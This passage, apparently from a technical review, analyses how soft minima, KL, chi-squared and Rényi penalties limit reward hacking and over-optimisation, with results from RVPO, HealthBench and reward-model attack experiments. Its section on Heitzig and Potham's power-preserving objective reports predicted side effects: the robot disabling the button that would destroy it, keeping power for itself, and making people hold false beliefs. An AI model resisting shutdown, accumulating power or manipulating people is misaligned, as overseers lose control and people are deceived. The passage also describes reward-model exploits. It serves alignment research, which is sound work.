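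The transform failed in Sokoban, where the agent must push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The failure appeared only in the later runs. In the workshop version, Smith and colleagues had reported a Sokoban score of 11.06, slightly above the threshold method's 10.91. The results also depended on the scale of the alignment rewards. Multiplying them by 10 raised the Sokoban score to 10.92, while multiplying them by 100 in BreakableBottles lowered the score to −3.49, far below the plain sum's 6.05. This sensitivity is unsurprising because the researchers designed the transform for values between about −3 and 3, and the rewards in these tasks varied much more widely.

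The advantage in BreakableBottles also disappeared when the agent transformed each reward as it arrived, instead of transforming its estimate of the long-run total. The two versions agree only when there is a single reward to transform, although Smith and colleagues expected them to agree in the long run. Ten penalties of 1 come to −17 when the agent transforms them one at a time, and to about −22,000 when it transforms their total.

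With many objectives, a transform this averse to losses can stop the agent from acting at all. An action that gains 2 on nine objectives and loses 3 on a tenth has a plain sum of 15 but a transformed sum of −9.2, so the agent prefers to do nothing. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suggest the agent ask a person for help whenever the transform rules out the action with the highest plain sum and no other usable plan exists.

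### Training a language model with a soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply the soft minimum to language-model training with many criteria. Their method changes one step of GDPO, a variant of GRPO for several rewards. In their main experiments it works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to a prompt. A judge model marks each answer as meeting or failing each of 5 to 17 criteria.
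2. For each criterion, the algorithm subtracts the average mark of the 16 answers and divides by the standard deviation. This puts all the criteria on the same scale.
3. The algorithm takes the soft minimum of each answer's standardised scores, where GDPO would take the mean. After a further standardisation over the whole batch, the result is the answer's advantage.
4. During training, the risk coefficient k rises steadily, for example from 0.5 to 2. The rule therefore starts close to an average and becomes more cautious.

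Suppose 15 of 16 answers give the correct dose of a drug but don't mention a rare side effect, while the other mentions the side effect but gets the dose wrong. That answer's standardised scores are −3.87 for the dose and +3.87 for the side effect, and each of the others scores +0.26 and −0.26. The two scores average 0 for every answer, so averaging doesn't favour the correct dose in training. At k = 2, the soft minimum is −3.53 for the answer with the wrong dose and −0.06 for the rest.

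Standardising also makes it harder to see which criteria the model is generally bad at. In this example, almost every answer leaves out the side effect, but the omission lowers an answer's score on that criterion by only 0.26. The method mainly penalises an answer for failing where other answers succeed.

### Results on HealthBench

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical prompts for 300 steps and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria. The figures below are averages over five training runs, with the best score during training given first and the score at the end second.

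| How training combined the criteria | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the raw marks | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| Mean of standardised scores (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
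| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The best scores are fairly similar, but the final scores differ widely. At 14B, the soft minimum ended at 0.217 and averaging at 0.042. The standard deviation for averaging was 0.084, which is what four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would give. The rise and fall in scores looks like over-optimisation, but unstable training could also cause a collapse to zero.

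These results are good evidence that the soft minimum performs better than averaging, since the gaps at 7B and 14B are several times larger than the likely error. The evidence that it beats the other alternatives is weaker. The plain minimum ended at 0.157 at 14B, and its scores varied so much between runs that five runs aren't enough to distinguish it reliably from the soft minimum.

The explicit variance penalty ended at 0.023 at 3B but slightly ahead of the soft minimum at 7B. With the coefficient of 1 that Montero and colleagues used, improving an answer's score on a criterion lowers its total once that score is more than 0.5 above the answer's average. This flaw probably matters in practice, because the standard deviation of an answer's scores across criteria was about 0.6 under GDPO, so many scores would be that far above average. The flaw doesn't explain why the penalty worked so much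 better on the larger models.

Balancing objectives more evenly can make some of them worse. In single runs at 7B parameters, the soft minimum improved accuracy, completeness and use of context, but communication quality and instruction following got somewhat worse. In another task, a model learnt to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The soft minimum improved the format faster than averaging the rewards did, but all the methods ended with similar accuracy on a separate test.

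### Choosing the coefficient

The results depended heavily on the choice of k. Montero and colleagues compared settings in single 7B runs and used HealthBench scores to choose between them. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave a score of zero. Constant values between 0.25 and 10 gave final scores between 0.010 and 0.129, with no clear relation to k.

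Some of this variation must be luck. The winning schedule was selected for a result of 0.204 but averaged only 0.152 over five runs, as the optimiser's curse would predict. The 3B and 14B results are a fairer test because the researchers chose the schedule at 7B and reused it unchanged.

The same experiments suggest a simpler remedy, which is to apply the criteria's weights after standardising. The criteria had weights such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, but standardising cancels any weights applied to the raw marks. When Montero and colleagues applied them afterwards and took a plain average, a single 7B run ended at 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. Averaging may therefore have done badly in the main comparison partly because it treated optional criteria as equal to essential ones.

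### When one of the rewards is noise

A rule that gives most weight to the lowest score might also give most weight to an unreliable judge. To test this, Montero and colleagues corrupted the scores for the criterion on which the 3B model was weakest. They then measured how much weight that criterion received, where 1 is an equal share.

| Corruption of the criterion | Weight under the soft minimum | Weight under the minimum |
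|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter of passes become fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| A quarter of all marks flip | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half of all marks flip | 1.19 | 2.10 |

Flipping half the marks makes the criterion's results random. The minimum then gives that criterion twice its fair share, while the soft minimum gives it only 19% extra. The HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01 in every case. But these errors were independent for each answer, so the model could not exploit them. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't cover a judge that consistently overrates some feature of the text.

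In the first row of the table, before any corruption, the model's weakest criterion got almost exactly an equal share of the weight, as the drug dose example would suggest. The method seems to direct attention to "bottleneck" criteria, as Montero and colleagues say it does, only when the failures are unusual within a group of answers.

### An objective that preserves human power

Heitzig and Potham build caution into a whole objective instead of adding it to existing rewards. Their robot tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, rather than to learn what they want, and it measures that ability in four stages.

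The first stage covers one person's goals. Let $C_g$ be the chance that a person reaches goal g, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and one who can choose between eight has 3 bits. The next stage combines people:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The last two stages combine moments in time and possible futures:

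$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

The robot then chooses softly among actions according to L, using the power-law rule described in the section on temperature.

The formula for people is a soft minimum in base 2, with a sum in place of an average. At ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, while two people with 0 and 2 bits give P = −0.32. The formula for time works the same way, so at η = 1 the robot prefers steady power to power that varies around the same average. For chance, suppose the total up to that stage is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The robot values this gamble the same as a certain −0.32 at ρ = 1 and a certain −0.54 at ρ = 2.

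| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$, the discount within $C_g$ | Goals that take longer to reach count for more |
| ζ (above 1) | Goals that a person can reach reliably count for more |
| ξ (above 0) | The least powerful people get more protection |
| η (above 0) | Power stays more even over time |
| γ (between 0 and 1) | Later power counts for more |
| ρ (above 0) | The robot does more to reduce uncertainty |

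The transform over goals curves the opposite way from the other transforms. At ζ = 2, four goals with a 50% chance each score 0 bits in total, while two certain goals score 1 bit. The robot therefore prefers to give people a few dependable options. This stage does not protect each goal separately, so the robot could close off one goal to make another more reliable.

### The axioms behind the formulas

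Heitzig and Potham derive the shapes of these transforms from axioms. Their proof for a single person takes three main steps:

- If a goal is equally reachable in two situations, it must not affect which situation ranks higher. Power is then a function of a sum with one term per goal.
- If a delay reduces every $C_g$ by the same factor, the ranking must not change. Each term must then be a power or a logarithm of $C_g$. Since some goals are out of reach, with $C_g = 0$, only positive powers are possible, and a preference for reliable goals makes the exponent greater than 1.
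- If a situation consists of two unconnected parts, their powers must add up. This gives the outer logarithm.

The argument for people is similar and uses the axiom that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total. For time and chance, the axioms allow a plain average or a formula that favours unevenness, as well as the cautious version. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious version because they want the robot to reduce inequality across time and possible outcomes.

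The axioms limit the parameters without fixing them. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, because a person with no control over k equally likely outcomes then has −log₂ k bits, the negative of the log₂ k bits that a person has who can choose any of them.

### Protecting a person's last choice

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each. The sum in the formula for P is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the first person falls to 0 bits, their term becomes 1. The second person's term shrinks as their power grows but never reaches zero, so the sum stays above 1 and P is lower than before, however much power the second person gains.

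The protection depends on the second person starting with at least 1 bit. If they start with none, the sum is 1.5. Raising them to 2 bits while the first person falls to none reduces the sum to 1.25, which the robot would count as an improvement.

Gains to a larger group can also outweigh one person's loss. If two others rise from 1 bit to 3 while the first person falls from 1 bit to none, the sum again falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others who have 1 bit each can't offset this loss if k is at most $2^{\xi}-1$. For eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, which is close to considering only the least powerful person.

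The guarantee also applies only within a single moment. With ξ and η both equal to 1 and little discounting, the robot may accept a temporary loss of someone's last remaining choice if everyone becomes much more powerful afterwards.

The formula sums over people instead of averaging, so each additional person lowers P unless their power is unlimited. For example, P falls from 1 to 0 when a second person joins the first and each has 1 bit of power. A robot that could influence how many people exist would therefore score higher with fewer of them. Heitzig and Potham mention population ethics and the question of who counts as human as open problems.

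### Tests and predicted side effects

There is little experimental evidence for this objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025) report one test, in a small grid where a locked door blocks a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The test involved only one person, so it could not show how the robot trades one person's power against another's. The 2026 version adds proofs but no experiments.

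Heitzig and Potham also work through simple cases by hand, and some of the predicted behaviour is unwelcome:

- **Resisting destruction.** The robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it expects its help to make a large enough difference, it may disable both.
- **Gaining power of its own.** In the earlier example of boxes of switches, people can read the labels on only a minority of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, so its own power grows faster than theirs.
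- **Withholding dangerous options.** In one example, a person with about 100 reachable goals might want a pill that causes a permanent coma. The robot provides it only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million.
- **Manipulating beliefs.** Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. Each will cooperate only if they expect the other not to. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum over people is 3.6 when both cooperate and 10 when only one does, so the robot prefers to make each of them wrongly expect the other to defect.

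Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all of these effects are undesirable, since the robot produces them only when they increase total human power by its own measure. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models. At ξ = 1, such errors matter most when they concern the people with the least power. Counting two reachable goals for someone who has one lowers their term in the sum from 1 to 0.5, while counting 200 for someone who has 100 lowers it only from 0.01 to 0.005.

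## Which errors in the reward do these methods withstand?

Each method so far limits the damage from some reward errors but does little about others. We can say exactly which errors a KL penalty protects a policy against. This also explains why the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, and why some researchers use a chi-squared penalty instead.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

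The adversary behind exponential utility changed the agent's beliefs about a reward. Now imagine one who looks at the agent's policy and then sets the true reward of every option. The agent sees the proxy U, the adversary chooses the error X, and the true reward is V = U − X. The adversary may choose any error that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{X(y)/\tau} \le 1.$$

Against every such error, a policy's average true reward is at least its penalised proxy score:

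$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The proof reuses the identity that led to the softmax. That identity still holds when any other function replaces U, and replacing U with X shows that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is at most τ times the logarithm of the sum above. That sum is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the average error is at most τ times the divergence.

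One permitted error reaches this limit exactly:

$$X(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The worst reward error the adversary can choose overrates the options that the agent picks more often than the reference policy does, and underrates those it picks less often. The penalised objective therefore equals the policy's true reward under that error, and the softmax policy, which maximises this objective, is the best policy against the adversary.

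*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) stated a result of this kind for agents that maximise reward plus entropy, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gave a fuller version. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) built on a theorem by Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) to find the exact set of reward changes that agents trained with KL penalties withstand. The result includes problems with many steps, where the condition applies in every state. In one example, an agent on a grid gains 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. On the square next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving towards the water, until the agent has no reason to prefer any move.

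### Errors inside and outside the set

Suppose there are two actions, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 0. The reference policy picks each half the time, and τ = 1. The softmax then picks A 88% of the time, and its penalised score is 1.43. The condition on the errors is that the average of $e^{X}$ over the two actions is at most 1.

| Error in A | Error in B | Average of $e^{X}$ | Softmax policy's true reward |
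|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −1.43 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.19 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −3 | 10.07 | −0.52 |

The top row is the worst case, in which both actions have a true reward of 1.43. The next row is also inside the set, and the other three are outside it. An error outside the set can push the true reward below 1.43, though it doesn't always, as the third row shows.

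The set of errors is narrower than "robust" suggests. Within it, the proxy can overrate an action with reference probability p by at most τ log(1/p), however much it underrates everything else. The limit for A is log 2, or 0.69. The limit is 13.8 at τ = 2 for the flawed action in the earlier example, which the reference policy picks once in 1,001 times. If that action scored 10 and had a true value of −990, the error of 1,000 would be far outside the set. The condition also implies that the proxy doesn't overrate the reference policy's options on average, so even a small overrating of A is outside the set unless the proxy underrates B.

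We can extend the guarantee to other errors by paying for them. For any X,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{X/\tau}\right].$$

If the error is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and variance σ², the extra term is σ²/(2τ). Raising the temperature τ shrinks this term but also increases the penalty on each nat of divergence.

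Using entropy in place of KL divergence gives the same policy but an odd account of which errors it withstands. The condition no longer includes reference probabilities, so the sum of $e^{X/\tau}$ over all actions must be at most 1. Every error must therefore be negative, which means that the true reward is higher than the proxy for every action. In the two-action example, the entropy objective is 2.13, which is higher than either action's score, so it could be a guarantee only if the reward increased. Eysenbach and Levine warn that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Their analysis also seemed to imply that a higher temperature could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that neither puzzle arises when the analysis uses KL divergence from a reference policy.

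### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The extra term in the guarantee is finite only if the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ is finite. If the error has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, that average is infinite at every temperature, so the guarantee fails. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is a weakness of KL penalties themselves, not only a gap in the proof.

These methods best withstand errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The softmax multiplies each option's probability by $e^{U/\tau}$, which equals $e^{V/\tau}$ times $e^{X/\tau}$. Because the true reward V and the error X are independent, the two factors act separately. The agent therefore selects for true reward exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy, and true reward never falls. For example, let V and X be normal with variances 1 and 9, and let τ = 1. The average proxy reward rises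 by 10 and the average true reward by 1. The policy ends up 5 nats from the reference, with 4.5 of those nats wasted on raising the error.

Kwa and colleagues state that in this case the true reward grows without limit as the penalty's coefficient goes to zero, if V has no upper limit. Their definition of "light-tailed" is slightly too broad for this claim, because it includes the exponential distribution, for which, as we saw, no best policy exists below a certain temperature. The argument works for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as the tails of a normal distribution.

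For heavy-tailed scores, they prove that some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Suppose a score above t has probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, for t above 1. Scores above one million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. An agent that raises this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average score. The divergence is about

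$$10^{-5}\,\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}.$$

If the probability of a score above t were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same shift would require about 10 nats. Under the heavy tail, the number of nats required keeps falling as t increases, because the agent needs extreme scores only about 10/t of the time and the logarithm grows too slowly to offset that decrease.

Such a policy is useless if the extreme scores are errors. When V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most 0.024. The proxy rises by 10 while the true reward stays almost the same as the reference policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieved nothing, though the true reward could fall if it also has a heavy lower tail.

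The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, the proxy reward and the divergence would probably grow together, so true reward could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, the agent can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Within a fixed KL budget, it does best by lowering answer quality to make its exploits more extreme.

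Selecting by rank does not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantiliser, picks at random among options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and is independent of V, the average true reward returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises, because almost every very high score comes from a huge error. With the $t^{-3}$ tail, the error exceeds 100 with probability one in a million, while a normally distributed V essentially never does. If V and X are both standard normal, a score of 100 most likely comes from 50 of each. A quantiliser's bound on harm still holds in the heavy-tailed case, but a very small q gives no benefit.

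Whether the error is independent of the true reward, V, matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Suppose V is standard normal and the error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward, and every tail is light. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, because that is where large errors occur. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the options above it approaches a limit of 1, because options with V near 1 need the smallest error in that range to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 0.

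### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

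Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

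These tests are reasonable evidence against a smooth power-law tail. With the $t^{-3}$ tail, the highest of 16,000 scores would typically be about 25, which is 27 standard deviations above the mean and would stand out on a plot. The tests are weaker evidence against rare exploits. If one answer in a billion earned an enormous score, neither 16,000 samples nor an imperfect search would be likely to find it. A model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the theory still describes what happens when the largest scores are big enough.

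In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to find token sequences that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, would overrate. The attack fed token IDs directly to the reward model, so the sequences did not have to be sensible text. With a KL penalty, the resulting scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This shows that exploitation can produce extreme scores, but the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, not under the trained attacker.

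If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the true reward were not independent, because text that triggers a high error may also have features that people dislike, as in the earlier example of answer length. Light tails therefore don't guarantee that a KL penalty will prevent over-optimisation.

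### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in probability ratios:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

The shift with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about $(10^{-5})^2/10^{-18}$, or 100 million. The earlier shift, which moved 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-billion action, has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

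By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can change the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy, times the square root of the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Scores with the $t^{-3}$ tail have a standard deviation of 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise its average score by at most 0.87. Such a policy can produce scores above one million at most once in a billion answers, which adds one or two thousandths to the average.

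The best policy also has a different shape. As Zhang and colleagues show, limiting the chi-squared divergence leads to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\max\{U(y)-t,\,0\}$$

for some threshold t, unless the limit is loose enough for the agent to pick only top-scoring options. A softmax weights options exponentially in the score, and this rule weights them linearly. At t = 0.5, a score of a million gets a million times the weight of a score of 1.5, which hardly matters when the reference probability is $10^{-18}$.

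Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, above zero, over the situations that the reference policy encounters. The two may differ by any amount in situations it never reaches. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and G its gain in true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

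$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

as long as the policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never reaches. To see why, split the standardised proxy reward into r times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The policy can't raise the remainder's average by more than that standard deviation times √χ², so any proxy gain beyond this must come from true reward.

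With a correlation of r = 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards and a chi-squared divergence of χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees none. The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation times √χ². The penalty is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and grows as the correlation falls.

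Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

$$G \ge r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

In the same example, the exact bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46 for a proxy gain of 0.9, up from 0.375. Both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the same policies count as safe improvements under either. The exact bound better estimates the size of the improvement and gives a different target for training.

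### Visited states instead of single actions

Training for language models usually penalises divergence between the trained policy's choices and the reference policy's in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. In their blood-sugar simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy can lower that cost by giving slightly less insulin each time. Each choice stays close to the reference policy's, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that writes one answer to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

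A second network learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, because no formula gives the frequency of visits directly. Its output estimates the probability ratio, and this estimate becomes part of the reward.

Besides the blood-sugar simulation, the experiments covered four environments, each with a known exploit:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that the motorway stays clear.
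- In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy for a large one.
- In the tomato grid, a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

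| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on actions | 6.86 |
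| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. For blood sugar, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing visited states, and very little came from the choice of divergence. Chi-squared mattered most in the tomato grid. In the language-model task, its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27. In the pandemic simulation, a variant that compared states alone did best, reaching −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared. The evidence is therefore stronger for comparing visited states than for chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients by true reward, which a developer usually can't do, although they found that chi-squared penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of coefficients.

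The guarantee does not cover states that the reference policy never reaches, where the true reward could be anything. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still entered such states, because the network that estimates the ratio had not trained for long enough. Longer training made these visits much rarer. In their own experiments, policies trained on the exact worst case stayed competitive on true reward. They also had the best worst-case returns, which is unsurprising because the method optimises worst-case return.

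Developers must also supply r, which describes how the proxy relates to the true reward, and they can check an assumed value only with true-reward data. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose ones between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment. Their method has a variant for developers who know more, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This variant reports the weights that would hurt the policy most, so developers can see which part of the proxy needs correcting. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward used features missing from the proxy.

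### When the variance is infinite

A chi-squared penalty fails in the same way as a KL penalty if the error's tail is heavy enough. Suppose a score above t has probability $t^{-1.5}$. The mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the correlation r is undefined and the bound guarantees nothing. Scores above $10^{12}$ have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-11}$ adds at least 10 to the average score but produces a chi-squared divergence of only 0.0001.

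Stricter measures of divergence handle heavier-tailed errors. The Rényi divergence of order α averages the probability ratio raised to a power that grows with α. It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy raises any probability, the factor that a quantiliser caps. Hölder's inequality gives the condition under which a limit on each divergence keeps the average error finite.

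| What the developer limits | What must be finite under the reference policy |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | The average of $e^{X/\tau}$ at some temperature |
| Chi-squared divergence (order 2) | The average of X² |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | The average of \|X\| to the power 4/3 |
| Largest probability ratio | The average of \|X\| |

With the $t^{-1.5}$ tail, a limit of order 4 bounds the growth in average error, but a chi-squared limit does not. All of these results concern only the average error and do not ensure that true reward rises.

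Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders 1 to 10 on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary reward-model scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model supplied the gold scores. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, but with Rényi orders of 2 and above it rose and levelled off. Results were similar in the token attack, where a separate reward model judged the decoded text.

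The comparison does not separate the shape of the penalty from its strength, because every run used a penalty coefficient of 1. For a given policy, a Rényi divergence of higher order is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the higher orders also penalised the policy more heavily. Tuning the KL coefficient would show how much of the benefit came from the shape of the penalty.

### Combining softness with a variance penalty

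A developer can combine the two families by subtracting a variance penalty from each option's mean score before applying the softmax:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\tfrac{a}{2}\sigma^2(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

Suppose the reward models disagree about one option, scoring it 3 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and all score another option exactly 2. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and a and τ are both 1. Without the variance penalty, the softmax picks the disputed option 73% of the time. The penalty lowers that option's score from 3 to 1, which reduces the probability to 27%.

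The best policy depends on where the error is. The table gives the average true reward if the mean scores are right, if the disputed option is really worth −1, and if the agreed option is really worth −5.

| Policy | Scores right | Disputed option worth −1 | Agreed option worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 3.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Softmax only | 2.73 | −0.19 | 0.85 |
| Variance penalty only | 2.00 | 2.00 | −5.00 |
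| Both | 2.27 | 1.19 | −2.85 |

The variance penalty protects against the error on which the reward models disagree, but it pushes the agent towards the option whose error they all share. The soft objective then limits the damage by keeping some probability on the other option. This protection is weak with only two options, and would be stronger if the reference policy spread its probability over many ordinary options.

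The objective subtracts the sum of two penalties, a/2 times the average variance of the options the agent picks and τ times the KL divergence. The reward lost when the scores are right is not additive. In the table, softness alone loses 0.27 and the variance penalty alone loses 1, but together they lose 0.73, because the softmax restores some probability to the disputed option.

A softmax and a variance penalty can lose more together than the sum of what each loses alone. If the disputed option has a mean of 5, the softmax alone loses 0.14, and the variance penalty alone loses nothing because the option still scores higher, 3 to 2. Together they lose 0.81, because the penalty shrinks the option's lead from 3 to 1 and the softmax then gives the worse option 27% of the probability. A developer who adds a variance penalty to a softmax should therefore tune τ again. If the two settings are tied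 by a = 1/τ, raising τ also lowers a. In the original example, raising τ to 2 lowers a to 1/2, which makes the options equal, so the agent picks the disputed one half the time. With a still at 1, it would do so 38% of the time.

Capping the reward also works well with a KL penalty, since a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed. With the $t^{-3}$ tail and a cap of 100, adding about 10 to the average requires the agent to reach the cap in a tenth of its answers. That takes a KL divergence of about 1 nat, compared with 0.0003 nats without the cap. But a cap also hides extreme rewards that are real, as the stock-trading example showed.

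Eysenbach and Levine combine a concave transform with softness to handle a different kind of error, one in the agent's model of how the world responds. They prove that training an agent with an entropy bonus on the logarithm of a positive reward, plus a term for the environment's randomness, maximises a lower bound on its worst-case performance when an adversary changes the environment's dynamics within limits. Calculating the extra term requires some knowledge of the environment, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot pushes a puck to a goal. With ordinary training it learnt a single route and almost always hit an obstacle added after training, whereas with an entropy bonus it learnt many routes and often got round the obstacle. They stress that this robustness appears only when the entropy bonus is fairly large.

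## How do softness and risk aversion affect exploration?

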